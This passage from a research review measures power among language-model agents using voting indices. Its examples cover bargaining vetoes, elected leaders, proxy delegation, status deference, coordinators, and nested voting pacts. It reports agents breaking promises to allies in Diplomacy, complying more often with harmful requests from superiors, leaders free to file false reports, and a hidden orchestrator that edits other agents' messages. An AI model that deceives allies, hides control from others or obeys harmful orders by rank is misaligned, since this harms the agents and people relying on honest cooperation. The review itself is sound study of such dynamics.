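For the Shapley–Shubik index, imagine the agents joining a group of supporters one at a time. The agent whose arrival gives the group enough votes is pivotal. The index is the share of all possible orders in which this happens to a given agent:

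SSᵢ = (orders in which i is pivotal) / n!

The Banzhaf index does not depend on order. It is based on how many of the 2ⁿ possible combinations of yes and no votes would have a different result if an agent switched its own vote. Dividing this count by 2ⁿ gives the probability that the agent's vote matters if every combination is equally likely. Dividing each agent's count by the sum of all counts gives normalised shares that add up to 1.

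An agent's share of the votes can differ considerably from its share of power. Das and Rezek reproduce an example from Banzhaf in which five representatives have 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1 votes, and a majority needs 5. The representative with 4 votes can win with any one partner, while the others can win without it only if all four agree. The normalised shares of power are 7/11 for the representative with 4 votes and 1/11 for each of the others, so the representative with 2 votes has no more power than those with 1.

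If five agents have one vote each, a decision needs three votes, and agent A has a veto, then a winning group must contain A and at least two of the other four. There are 11 such groups: six with two others, four with three and one with all four. A's departure would defeat all of them. Agent B's departure would defeat only the three groups that consist of A, B and one other agent. The same is true of each remaining agent, so the counts are 11 for A and 3 for each of the others, or 23 in all.

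A is pivotal whenever it arrives third, fourth or fifth, which happens in 3/5 of the orders, so its Shapley–Shubik index is 3/5. The other four share the remaining 2/5 equally.

| | A, with a veto | Each other agent | Each agent if nobody has a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdings | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Votes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Combinations, out of 32, in which a switch changes the result | 22 | 6 | 12 |
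| Normalised Banzhaf share | 11/23 (0.48) | 3/23 (0.13) | 1/5 |
| Shapley–Shubik share | 3/5 | 1/10 | 1/5 |
| Coleman's power to prevent action | 1 | 3/11 | 3/8 |
| Coleman's power to initiate action | 11/21 | 1/7 | 3/8 |

The Shapley–Shubik shares match the unequal division of 60, 10, 10, 10 and 10 units. The Gini coefficient is therefore 0.4 for voting power and zero for holdings.

The last two rows use a distinction that the sociologist James Coleman introduced. Power to prevent action is the share of winning groups that an agent could defeat by leaving. Power to initiate action is the share of losing groups that it could make winning by joining. Agent A can block any decision, but it can turn only about half of the losing groups into winning ones. "Initiate" is slightly misleading here, because it means completing a majority, not making a proposal.

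Das and Rezek mainly criticize these indices for relying on an assumption about how likely the possible votes are. This assumption matters a great deal for language models. If five agents each voted yes independently 98% of the time, the rate in Emergence World's Claude town, A's vote would determine the result in more than 99.9% of decisions and each other agent's in about 0.1%, so the indices would greatly understate A's advantage. The indices also need adjusting if agents give their votes to a proxy or vote as a bloc, and calculating them exactly takes a lot of computation in large groups.

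### Three vetoes and one proposer

Fuad Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, tests bargaining in which every agent has a veto but only one makes the offer that goes to a vote. A language model plays three representatives, each instructed to get the best payoff for its own constituency. If the vote fails, each constituency receives a fallback payoff.

The main experiment used Qwen3-Next-80B and required unanimity. Each game had four plans: a fallback, two compromises that would benefit all three parties, and a plan that was best for the proposer but would leave another party worse off than the fallback. Before the offer, the party at risk of a loss could publicly request a plan, but the proposer did not have to offer it. These are the payoffs in one game, with their Gini coefficients.

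| Plan | Proposer | Party at risk | Third party | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0.005 |
| Requested compromise | 51 | 58 | 60 | 0.036 |
| Other compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 0.043 |
| Proposer's offer | 77 | 33 | 71 | 0.162 |

The proposer ignored the request and offered a plan that would have given the three parties 77, 33 and 71 points. The party at risk voted no, so everyone received the fallback. By the Gini coefficient, the fallback was the best result available, although the requested plan would have given the parties 10, 16 and 18 points more than the fallback did. The plans rank in the same order by the Herfindahl index, with the fallback almost exactly at the minimum of one third.

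Ali repeated the exercise in 60 games, each with two copies of the proposer. Both copies received the same payoffs, the same request and a reminder that the offer needed three yes votes. One also received a count of how many parties would gain under each plan, which it could have worked out from the payoffs. Plans that benefited everyone passed in 6 of the 60 games without the counts and in 31 with them, an increase of 41.7 percentage points (95% interval 18.8 to 58.5). In 26 games such a plan passed only with the counts, and in one game only without them.

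The party at risk had asked for a mutually beneficial plan in all 60 games. The voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the party at risk rejected all 83 that would have hurt it. The proposer's choice of offer therefore determined every outcome. In the game above, the veto kept its holder from ending up 9 points below the fallback, but it could not secure the 16 points that the requested plan would have added.

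A power index would not distinguish the proposer from the other two representatives. Each of the three has a share of 1/3 on both indices, under either unanimity or majority rule. On Coleman's measures, moving from majority rule to unanimity raises each representative's power to prevent action from 1/2 to 1 and lowers its power to initiate action from 1/2 to 1/7. All three still have identical scores, because none of these measures includes the right to propose.

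A separate experiment with GPT-4.1 compared the two rules. In 12 games with conflicting interests, each played under two message conditions, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule, and all 15 made one constituency lose points. Only two passed under unanimity, and both benefited everyone. Giving every agent a veto prevented one agent from being sacrificed but left most games at the fallback. The veto holders may be partly responsible, since the other two representatives never nominated the available compromise in any of their 24 counteroffers under unanimity, whereas the party at risk in the Qwen games did.

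The proposer used its power poorly. In the game shown above, it received 41 points but could have had 57 by offering the other compromise, the best plan for it that the others had reason to accept. A proposer picking plans at random would have proposed a mutual gain half the time, far more often than Qwen did without the counts and about as often as it did with them. Each game had only one final vote, so the study demonstrates leverage but not lasting dominance. A society that kept the same proposer for many rounds would be a closer test of dominance, particularly if the others could replace it.

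### Negotiations that combine both powers

Older studies often gave one agent both the right to make the final proposal and a veto. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) adapted an exercise from negotiation teaching in which six parties discuss a construction project, with five issues and 720 possible deals. Each party has a secret score for every deal, up to 100 points, and a minimum score it will accept. After 24 rounds of discussion, a leading party makes the final proposal. It succeeds if at least five parties reach their minimum, including the leading party and a second party that funds the project.

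The researchers then told one party to be greedy, which meant maximising its own score while still seeking a deal. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated the test with two other models. The table shows how often the final deal succeeded.

| Who is greedy | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
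| Nobody | 81% | 55% | 85% |
| The leading party | 27% | 45% | 50% |
| One party without a veto | 57% | 80% | 95% |

Greed in the leading party reduced agreement with all three models. Greed in a party without a veto reduced agreement only with GPT-4 and increased it with the other two models. Each figure in the replication comes from 20 games, so the fall from 55% to 45% is a difference of two games and could easily be due to chance, but the fall from 85% to 50% is less likely to be.

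The leading party and the funder each have a veto and a normalised Banzhaf share of 5/22, against 3/22 for each of the other four parties. But only the leading party chooses the deal. *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (García, Hájková and colleagues, 2025) notes that the other five parties do not cast votes. The program records a yes whenever a deal reaches a party's minimum, so these five can affect the result only by persuading the leading party.

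To test how much this persuasion achieved, García and colleagues had a GPT-4o mini agent in the leading role propose a deal without any contact with the others. It found an acceptable deal in 90% of runs after a single call and in 80% after six, compared with 80% after a full negotiation. The Gini coefficient of the parties' scores was 0.11, 0.13 and 0.11 respectively. Excluding the other five parties from the discussion therefore had almost no effect on the success rate or on measured inequality.

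This is close to a laboratory case of one agent deciding for everyone while payoffs stay fairly equal, but the design limits what it can show about dominance. The game's description reveals much of what the other parties want, and the leading party was instructed to compromise. Each condition had only ten runs. The scores measure each party's satisfaction on its own private scale, so equal scores are weaker evidence of equality than equal sums of money would be.

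*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) removes both agenda control and the veto. Its five parties take turns to propose, cast real votes, and need four votes for a deal, so no party can block one alone. The paper also proposes a measure called counterfactual blame. It covers only proposals that failed by a single vote, because each rejection of those was decisive. A party's score is the share of these proposals it voted against, leaving out its own. A power index, by contrast, counts votes that could be decisive under the rules, whether or not they ever were. Counterfactual blame would miss a veto that went unused because nobody dared to propose anything its holder disliked.

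Real votes did little to protect agents that could not tell when to refuse an offer. For the baseline games with GPT-5.4-Mini in its non-reasoning mode, Sarker and colleagues report an agreement rate of 99.5% and a 67.8% rate of invalid agreements, in which a party accepted less than its own fallback. With reasoning switched on, the rate of invalid agreements was 14.7%. Ali's Qwen voters never accepted less than their fallback, perhaps because they saw an explicit comparison between it and the offer.

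### Strong positions that models fail to use

Language models also often fail to benefit from a strong bargaining position. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models negotiate the sale of a house, with each model playing both buyer and seller. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000. In an earlier study, human negotiators typically settled at the midpoint, $230,000.

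Shah and colleagues then varied the two sides' bargaining power. A strong seller had a house in high demand and was in no hurry, while a weak one wanted to sell quickly in a recession. A strong buyer had several similar houses to choose from, and a weak buyer had a growing family and no other leads. The table gives the median price, in thousands of dollars, when the agents also had details of the house and its neighbourhood.

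| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 232.5 | 232.5 | 230.0 | 233.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 233.8 |

Two of the models settled at the same price in all four situations. With o4-mini, weak sellers received nearly $9,000 more than strong ones, and strong buyers paid slightly more than weak ones. A stronger position helped only GPT-4.1-mini's buyers.

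The pattern of concessions did not consistently reflect bargaining strength either. Shah and colleagues calculated a rigidity score, which is close to 1 when an agent concedes only in a short burst and close to 0 when it concedes steadily. GPT-4.1-nano was more rigid when its position was strong (0.71) than when it was weak (0.54), as one would expect of a negotiator responding to its position. But when the researchers removed the details about the house, the pattern reversed, with scores of 0.24 when strong and 0.74 when weak.

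The study is good evidence that these models did not respond to descriptions of power, but weaker evidence that they would ignore power built into the rules. Strong and weak sellers had the same minimum price, and strong and weak buyers had the same maximum, so an agent that looked only at the numbers had little reason to change its behaviour. By contrast, Ali's fallback payoffs and SovSim's order of moves affect what agents can obtain. The models are also small and date from 2024 and 2025, and Shah and colleagues' claim that better models negotiate no better rests on comparisons among these four.

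A proposer may also not use its full power because it is unsure what would happen after a rejection. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) argues that legislators may offer relatively equal divisions for this reason. To exploit the weakest partner, a proposer must work out who that is, which requires predicting the rest of the negotiation, and an equal division limits the damage if the prediction is wrong. If language models behave similarly, near-equal payoffs could reflect a powerful agent's uncertainty, and a model that predicts others better might divide things less equally under the same rules.

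Ali's data suggest that a small amount of help can change which plans proposers choose. In a test on saved negotiations, some proposers saw how many parties each plan would benefit and were told to assume that voters support gains and oppose losses. This help made them 31.9 percentage points more likely to choose the plan that was best for themselves among those with enough likely supporters. No one voted on these offers, so the test measures only the proposers' choices. Under unanimity the help led to more compromises, because a plan needed to benefit all three parties to pass. Under majority rule a plan needs to benefit only two, so a proposer that calculates well has no need to protect the third.

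## Authority delegated to a leader, proxy or coordinator

The right to propose or veto usually comes from the rules of a simulation. Agents can also create authority themselves by electing a leader, giving their votes to a proxy, or falling into the habit of following one agent's suggestions. A designer can appoint a coordinator with much the same effect, and none of these arrangements requires a transfer of money or goods.

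### Elected and fixed leaders

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentElect, a simulation in which eight agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. After each harvest, the remaining stock multiplies by a random factor between 1 and 3, capped at 100 tons. A run lasts at most six cycles and ends early if the stock falls below five tons.

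Each cycle has five phases. In the policy phase, the candidates write agendas for managing the lake. In the election, each voter reads the agendas and votes for one, and the candidate with the most votes becomes leader. In the harvest phase, every agent sees the winning agenda and then privately chooses its catch, but no agent has to follow the agenda. The leader alone then sees how much each agent took and how much is left, and opens the discussion phase with a written report, which may be false. The other agents learn the true figures in later cycles. In the last phase, reflection, the agents draw lessons for the next cycle.

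Faulkner and colleagues compare groups with no leader, groups in which one agent of a chosen type leads throughout, and groups that hold an election among four candidates every cycle. The types differ in how much weight a leader or candidate gives to the others' outcomes. A prosocial agent aims for everyone to do well, an altruistic one puts the group ahead of itself, an individualistic one considers only its own catch, and a competitive one also aims for the others to do badly.

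Across three models, Faulkner and colleagues report that elected leadership raised social welfare (the group's total catch) by 55.4% and survival time by 128.6% compared with no leader. A simple average over their eight sets of results gives smaller gains of about 43% in welfare and 58% in survival time. The benefit varied by model. When the prompt asked for honesty, leaderless groups running on Gemini 2.5 Flash lasted slightly longer than those with elected leaders, but caught only about half as much fish.

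The table shows the results for GPT-4o with the same request for honesty.

| Setting | Total catch, in tons | Cycles survived | Equality of catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prosocial leader | 220.6 | 5.8 | 0.97 |
| Fixed altruistic leader | 181.9 | 5.2 | 0.90 |
| Fixed individualistic leader | 165.1 | 3.2 | 0.76 |
| Fixed competitive leader | 101.2 | 1.1 | 0.78 |
| Elected leader | 178.6 | 4.5 | 0.79 |
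| No leader | 118.1 | 1.9 | 0.76 |

The paper calls the equality figures a Gini index, but higher values mean more equal catches, as with Borah's payoff equality. Catches under a fixed prosocial leader were therefore almost perfectly equal, although one agent set policy in every cycle. Groups under a competitive leader usually collapsed in the first cycle. Groups with elected leaders lasted four times as long but had about the same equality score. In a group of eight, the score is 0.78 even when one agent takes 35 of the 100 tons and the other seven split the rest equally.

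Catches were less equal in the elected groups mainly because of the types of agent in them. In groups with one candidate of each type, the competitive candidate took about 11.5 tons per cycle, while the prosocial and altruistic ones took about 4.7. Voters mostly chose prosocial or altruistic leaders and often gave the competitive candidate no votes, so the agent with the largest catch usually had the least authority.

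When only the fixed leader's type changed, from prosocial to competitive, average survival fell from 5.8 cycles to 1.1. The leader's own catch explains only part of this. Competitive leaders took about 35 tons, so the other seven agents must have taken roughly nine tons each to empty the lake, compared with just under five each under a prosocial leader. Leaderless groups overfished too, which suggests that prosocial leaders restrained the others more than competitive leaders incited them. The leader's type clearly affected everyone's outcome, but judging whether this was dominance would also require knowing how much one follower's behavior could change the leader's outcome, which the study does not test.

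Elected leaders produced 16.7% higher welfare and 35.5% longer survival than fixed leaders, but the average for fixed leaders includes types that voters would have rejected. With GPT-4o, a fixed prosocial leader did better than elected leaders on every measure in the table. Elections seem to help mainly by letting a group remove a bad leader, which also makes lasting dominance harder.

Faulkner and colleagues also tried to measure influence by counting how often agents mentioned one another or nominated one another to speak next. In groups with one candidate of each type, prosocial candidates scored 82.6 and competitive ones 63.4, but the difference was not statistically significant. In groups with more self-interested candidates, the individualistic ones outscored the prosocial ones on a measure that gives more weight to mentions from agents that are often mentioned themselves. They conclude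 that candidates can lose elections and stay influential. However, a rebuke counts the same as an endorsement, so the counts measure attention and are weak evidence of whose advice the others followed when they chose their catch.

### Votes passed to a proxy

With proxy voting, each agent decides whether to vote or to let another agent vote on its behalf. Liquid democracy also lets a proxy pass its own vote, and all the votes it has received, to another agent.

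Suppose five agents hold 20 units each and decide by majority. D and E give their votes to A, while B and C keep theirs. A now has three of the five votes and decides everything. The table compares this with other delegations.

| Delegations | Votes of A, B, C, D, E | Gini coefficient of votes | Herfindahl index of votes | Who can pass a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.20 | Any three agents |
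| D to A, E to B | 2, 2, 1, 0, 0 | 0.48 | 0.36 | Any two of A, B and C |
| D and E to A | 3, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.56 | 0.44 | A alone |
| Everyone to A | 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.80 | 1 | A alone |

The Gini coefficient of holdings is zero in every row. The coefficient of votes is a better measure, but it can still mislead. When E gives its vote to A instead of B, the coefficient rises only from 0.48 to 0.56, although A goes from having the same power as B and C to having all of it. When B and C then delegate to A as well, the coefficient rises much further, but A gains no power.

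The standard Banzhaf index handles these cases correctly if the delegations are fixed. But if D and E can take their votes back, A depends on them. *Power in Liquid Democracy* (Zhang and Grossi, 2020) proposes a delegative Banzhaf index that reflects this dependence. It considers every group of supporters and counts a delegated vote only if the group contains the agent that gave it, the agent that finally casts it, and every intermediary. An agent's score is the probability that it is pivotal, as in the standard index before normalisation.

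In the five-agent example, a winning group must contain A and at least two of the others. The delegative index therefore gives A 11/16 and each of the others 3/16, the same scores as if A had a veto and nobody had delegated. The standard index gives A 1 and the others 0. The standard index is the better guide if delegations bind for a long time, and the delegative index is better if agents can revoke them before any vote.

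The delegative index can also distinguish between agents with equal vote totals. Zhang and Grossi give an example with four agents in which three votes are enough to win. In one version, agent 1 delegates to agent 2, agent 2 to agent 3, and agent 3 to agent 4. In the other, agents 1, 2 and 3 delegate directly to agent 4.

| | Chain (1 to 2 to 3 to 4) | Direct delegation to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes that agent 4 casts | 4 | 4 |
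| Gini coefficient of votes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Delegative index of agent 4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Delegative index of agent 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Delegative index of agent 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Delegative index of agent 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

Agent 4 casts all four votes whether the others delegate to it directly or through a chain, but it has half as much power in the chain. If agent 3 withdraws from the chain, agent 4 loses three votes at once, whereas each withdrawal under direct delegation removes at most one. Agents 2 and 3 cast no votes in the chain but are as powerful as agent 4. Agent 1 has no power because its vote reaches agent 4 only together with those of agents 2 and 3, and the votes of agents 2, 3 and 4 are already enough to win.

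*Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns* (2025) similarly criticizes counting delegations. It supposes that every agent votes directly half the time. The agent at the end of a very long chain then casts only about two votes on average (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on), because the chain usually breaks close to it. An agent with 10,000 direct delegators would cast 5,001 on average.

These calculations require knowing who delegates to whom. Colley, Delemazure and Gilbert (2023), in *Measuring a Priori Voting Power*, estimate power before anyone has delegated, using the network of permitted delegations. Suppose three agents decide by majority. A must vote, while B and C can each vote yes, vote no or delegate to A. If every option is equally likely, A's vote determines the result with probability 7/9, while a direct vote by B or C does so with probability 1/3. Without delegation, the probability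 would be 1/2 for all three. A therefore has an advantage before anyone delegates to it. Exact calculation is impractical for large networks, but sampling random delegations gives a good estimate.

Zhang and Grossi also simulated agents that wanted both correct decisions and power for themselves. Power was more equal when agents had fewer proxies to choose from. It was also more equal when agents cared more about power, presumably because they were less willing to give their votes away. These agents followed equations, so language models might behave differently.

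### How human proxies used their votes

Germany's Pirate Party ran liquid democracy on a large scale through the platform LiquidFeedback. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) analysed 499,009 votes on 6,517 proposals between 2010 and 2013. The platform had 13,836 registered users, who made 14,964 delegations. Members could delegate their vote on everything, on one policy area or on a single issue, and take it back at any time. All votes were public.

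Delegations became more concentrated over time, as measured by the Gini coefficient of delegations received, and members increasingly delegated to people who did not delegate to them in return. Only 38 voters ever had more than 100 delegations. Before the delegation, members and their proxies had voted the same way only 61% of the time, compared with 51% for a random pair of members.

Kling and colleagues distinguish between potential and exercised power. Voters had potential power if they had enough votes to decide the result, given how everyone else voted. They exercised it if the result would have been different without them. On average, the ratio of exercised to potential power was only 0.34, because the most powerful delegates usually voted with the majority. Removing all delegated votes would have left 84.9% of the results unchanged, assuming that members who delegated would otherwise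 not have voted.

The standard power indices underestimated potential power, partly because the average member approved about 71% of proposals instead of the half that the indices assume. An index that allowed for this bias toward approval, and for members' tendency to agree about each proposal, gave the best predictions.

Kling and colleagues attribute the delegates' restraint to public voting, sensible choices of delegate and the threat of losing delegations. They also warn that delegates who now leave their power unused may later use it. A simulation might lack these safeguards, for instance if agents cannot see how their proxy voted.

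### Deference to higher status

An agent can also give up a decision by habitually adopting another agent's opinion. Several experiments from 2026 tested whether language models do this when a prompt gives one of them a higher status.

Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, had two GPT-4.1-nano agents rate the sentiment of a film review, see each other's ratings, and then keep or change their own. When the prompts called one agent a senior expert and team leader and the other a junior trainee, the junior moved towards the senior's rating in 59% of trials, and the senior moved towards the junior's in 24%. When the agents had equal status, the rates were 42% and 44%. When the prompts described the agents' credentials without ranking them, the gap was only six percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

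The prompts in the main experiment also specified whose judgement should take precedence, so the junior was partly following instructions, as Barkett acknowledges. The result is therefore weaker evidence of a social instinct. The instruction matters less for the question of dominance, because a designer can give an agent lasting influence over others with the same resources and abilities by writing one such line into a prompt.

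Barkett also paired GPT-4.1-nano with the older, weaker GPT-3.5-turbo and concludes that differences in capability outweigh status, but the data don't clearly support this. With equal status, GPT-4.1-nano changed its rating in 76% of trials and GPT-3.5-turbo in 78%, so neither deferred much more than the other. Both rates may be high because different models disagree more often than two copies of the same model, which gives them more occasions to change a rating. GPT-3.5-turbo changed its rating in 74% to 78% of trials whatever its status, while GPT-4.1-nano did so in only 37% when it was the senior partner. Status therefore seems to have made GPT-4.1-nano less likely to change its rating without making GPT-3.5-turbo more likely to do so.

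Longer conversations show a similar pattern. In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had one agent play an ordinary member of the public and another play an authority figure, such as a judge, leader or expert. The two discussed for 12 turns which of two texts was better. With DeepSeek R1 on one set of texts, the ordinary agent agreed with the leader's initial choice 81% of the time before the leader spoke and 96% by the fourth turn. Agreement can rise in any discussion, but Choi and colleagues found that authority figures held their positions while ordinary agents were flexible. Authority figures that stayed neutral did not have this influence. GPT-4o's authority figures stayed neutral in 12% to 45% of cases, which made its authority effect look weaker.

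Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, used more natural status differences. They gave agents roles from 14 workplace pairs, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef, and had one try to persuade the other. All six models were more persuasive in the higher-status role, but the gaps were small. The rate of successful persuasion rose from 25.0% to 30.9% with Qwen 2.5 7B, from 19.5% to 23.2% with GPT-4.1, and from 15.7% to 18.2% with GPT-5. Within a model family, larger models generally had smaller gaps.

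Agents were also more likely to carry out a harmful request from a superior. With GPT-4.1, compliance was 6.1% when the requester had lower status and 9.8% when it had higher status. The gaps in persuasion mostly shrank slightly over 15 turns but did not disappear. A GPT-5 judge scored the conversations and matched human annotators about four times out of five. Scoring errors unrelated to status would tend to shrink the gaps, but a judge biased toward senior job titles could exaggerate them.

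Vijjini and colleagues then told the models to suppress the effect. GPT-5's persuasion rates fell to 1.6% and 1.8%, which almost eliminated the gap but also almost eliminated persuasion. Smaller open models changed much less.

A job title alone therefore gives an agent a modest advantage, far below the 35-point gap in Barkett's experiment. The advantage could still matter in a society where the same agents meet for hundreds of rounds, but none of these experiments ran long enough to show whether it grows or fades. They measured opinions and compliance, and the agents had no resources for a Gini coefficient to measure.

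### Coordinators in task teams

Teams without an appointed leader rarely develop one. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of agents that had no assigned roles, shared a forum and worked on technical problems for up to 12 hours. Of 707 runs with Qwen3.8-27B, 149 contained at least eight instructions to a named teammate. One agent gave most of the instructions throughout the run in only five of those 149.

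In one of the five runs, five agents searched for the source of groundwater contamination. Each could submit an answer every two minutes, so all five had equal access to the scarcest resource. Agent 4 found a promising region. Eight minutes later, agent 2 thanked it and began to divide up the search. Over about five hours, agent 2 ruled some directions off limits, settled a dispute with a single experiment and assigned numbered steps to teammates, who cited its posts as their plan. It wrote 31 of the run's 56 instructions to named teammates.

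Agent 2 then told agent 4 to stop submitting along the main line of search. Agent 4 agreed, and its submissions fell from 9.1 to 4.0 per 20 minutes. About 50 minutes later, agent 2 took over the step that agent 4 had been waiting to try, and agent 4 agreed to stand by again. If the other agents had kept submitting at 9.1 per 20 minutes, the Gini coefficient would have been only about 0.10 for submissions and zero for submission rights.

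The submission logs confirm what the messages suggest, so this case is unusually direct evidence that one agent can control another without extra resources or formal authority. But the control was limited, since agent 4 returned to a normal rate within a couple of hours. The team's best score rose from 67.9 to 73.05 after agent 2 stopped coordinating, and the team finished fourth of ten. Wang and colleagues rightly treat the case as an observation, because a single run cannot show what the team would have done without agent 2.

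Appointed coordinators have far more control. Wang and colleagues also tested teams in which one agent, the manager, assigned all the work to nine others, which waited for instructions and could not talk to each other. On the groundwater problem, the best of ten such teams scored 68.4, below the average of 76.5 for teams without a manager. The manager became a bottleneck because every finding had to pass through it.

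Coordinators do better when agents must agree on a single commitment. In *Worse Together* (2026), agents representing 4, 8 or 16 users make a joint arrangement, such as a food order with a spending limit. A single coordinator fulfilled the group's request about twice as often as agents that dealt with one another as equals. Agents in the leaderless teams often paid before reading their messages. With Claude Opus 5, blocking payment until the paying agent had read its messages made 73.1% of the failed runs succeed, so a simple rule can provide much of the benefit of a coordinator without giving one agent authority over the rest.

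Naming an agent coordinator does not always make it a leader. In the coding teams of *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), the researchers told one agent that it was the coordinator but did not tell its teammates. The agent did not gain a leading position in the team's communication. In a replication that kept the grading tests out of the agents' reach, teams with and without a coordinator performed equally well.

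Other coordinators clearly influence their teams. *Leadership as Coordination Control* (2026) tests one that reads every agent's answer and writes advice to each. With gemma-4-31B-it, accuracy was 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points lower than if the team had simply voted on its initial answers, and the gap was larger when compared with a team without a coordinator. Given the size of these drops, the advice almost certainly affected the agents' answers. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) identifies 1,702 records of team discussions with a coordination failure. In 1,379 of them, a moderator, supervisor or other step that combined the agents' work chose badly, left a conflict unresolved or made an error worse.

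Agents may not know that they have a coordinator. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) compares a visible team leader with a hidden one that edits and redistributes the others' messages. Workers receive the edited messages as automatic policy updates, and each worker's prompt includes the sentence "You are an equal team member." AgentElect's method of counting mentions would miss a hidden leader because the workers would have no reason to name it.

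## Alliances that let one agent steer a majority

Agents can promise one another to vote the same way. A few of these promises, each among a smaller group within the last, can give one agent control of the whole group, even though every member has the same money and voting rights. Each agent still casts its own vote, so the promises don't leave the kind of record that delegation does, where someone has to count the votes a proxy casts.

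### How nine equal votes become one

Suppose nine agents, A to I, hold 20 units each and settle yes-or-no questions by majority, which takes five votes. A, B, C, D and E agree to hold a private vote before each decision and then all vote publicly for whatever most of them prefer, which gives the five control of every outcome. If A, B and C then make the same pact among themselves without telling D and E, any two of those three can decide for all nine.

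Suppose five of nine agents, A to E, agree to vote in private first and then all support the result in the public vote. A, B and C have the same agreement among themselves before the vote of five. If only A and B want a new rule, they outvote C, and all three support it in the vote of five. The three then outvote D and E, and all five support it in public. The rule passes by five votes to four, although seven of the nine agents oppose it. If B always follows A, then A can pass a rule that the other eight oppose.

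The table gives the probability that an agent's own preference determines the result, assuming that the agents' preferences are independent and equally likely to be yes or no.

| Pacts in force | A | B | C | D and E (each) | F to I (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Five vote together | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Three of the five vote together | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
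| B also follows A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A power index computed from the official rules would give all nine agents the same score in every row. Nobody's holdings need to change either, since the vote may be about who does which job.

Higher thresholds and larger groups require more layers, but not many. In a town of ten that needs seven votes to pass a law, like the one where Flora won its tax in Emergence World, an agent would need nested pacts of seven, four, three and two members. In a group of a thousand, it would need ten nested pacts, but 500 agents would have to keep their promises to the one at the centre.

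Those promises are the weak point, because the rule in the example passes by a single vote and one defector can defeat it. When only A wants the rule, B, C, D and E must all vote against their own preferences. If each keeps its promise 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four do so in 66% of decisions. That falls to 18% if each keeps its promise 65% of the time, and to 6% if each does so 50% of the time.

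The example also assumes that D and E either don't find out about the inner pact or get something else in return for accepting it. Although the first pact made them more powerful, the second left them with no influence. Once they realise this, they can join F, G, H and I in a new majority of six. A could try to keep them with favours or threats, but favours paid in money would show up in the agents' holdings.

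### Whether language models keep promises to allies

The board game Diplomacy is a demanding test of such promises. Seven European powers negotiate and then submit their orders simultaneously, so a player can promise to help a neighbour and attack it instead. Six powers start with three supply centres, the territories that sustain armies, and Russia starts with four, so the initial Gini coefficient is only 0.04. Winning takes 18 of the 34 centres.

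In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had various language models play France against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. In eight games for each of four models, they used one GPT-4o judge to identify France's promises and another to compare those promises with its next orders. The table shows the percentage of promises that France broke.

| Model playing France | To stay neutral | Not to attack | To join an attack | To support another's unit |
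|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 10.4 | 18.9 | 59.8 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3 | 25.3 | 34.1 | 62.3 | 74.4 |
| Mistral-Small | 23.2 | 28.7 | 78.1 | 76.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 29.9 | 49.3 | 61.6 | 71.8 |

Overall, the models broke between 35.2% (Gemini-2.5-Flash) and 51.2% (Kimi-K2) of their promises. They mostly kept promises to leave someone alone but mostly broke promises to do something for an ally. A voting pact is closer to a promise to do something for an ally, because it requires members to act against their own preferences. If agents kept such promises only 40% of the time, the best rate in the last two columns, a chain of four would hold in less than 3% of decisions.

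Some of the broken promises were probably mistakes. The judges counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and the game engine rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders. Orders to support another unit were often invalid. The judges also disagreed about one message in six. Even so, a mistake does as much damage as a betrayal to a pact that depends on every vote.

Duffy and colleagues also found that powers became less friendly towards a player as its army grew. This reaction makes it harder to gain control by conquest, but it depends on the others seeing the player's strength. They would have less reason to unite against the leader of a secret voting pact whose holdings were the same as everyone else's.

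One agent could still win most of these games. When the researchers gave more aggressive instructions to Devstral-Small, playing as France, it won nine games out of ten, up from three. It won by capturing nearly twice as many supply centres, so measuring holdings would have revealed its rise.

A promise is easier to keep when it requires only a vote. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) tested ten models on 22 games. In two of them, Survivor and Dead Last, players form alliances and vote one another out. GPT-5-mini kept 98% of the alliances it declared and GPT-4o kept 83%. Random play would have kept 73%, presumably because a random vote usually falls on someone other than the ally. At these rates, a chain of four promises would hold 92% of the time for GPT-5-mini and 47% for GPT-4o, but sparing an ally is less of a sacrifice than voting against one's own preference.

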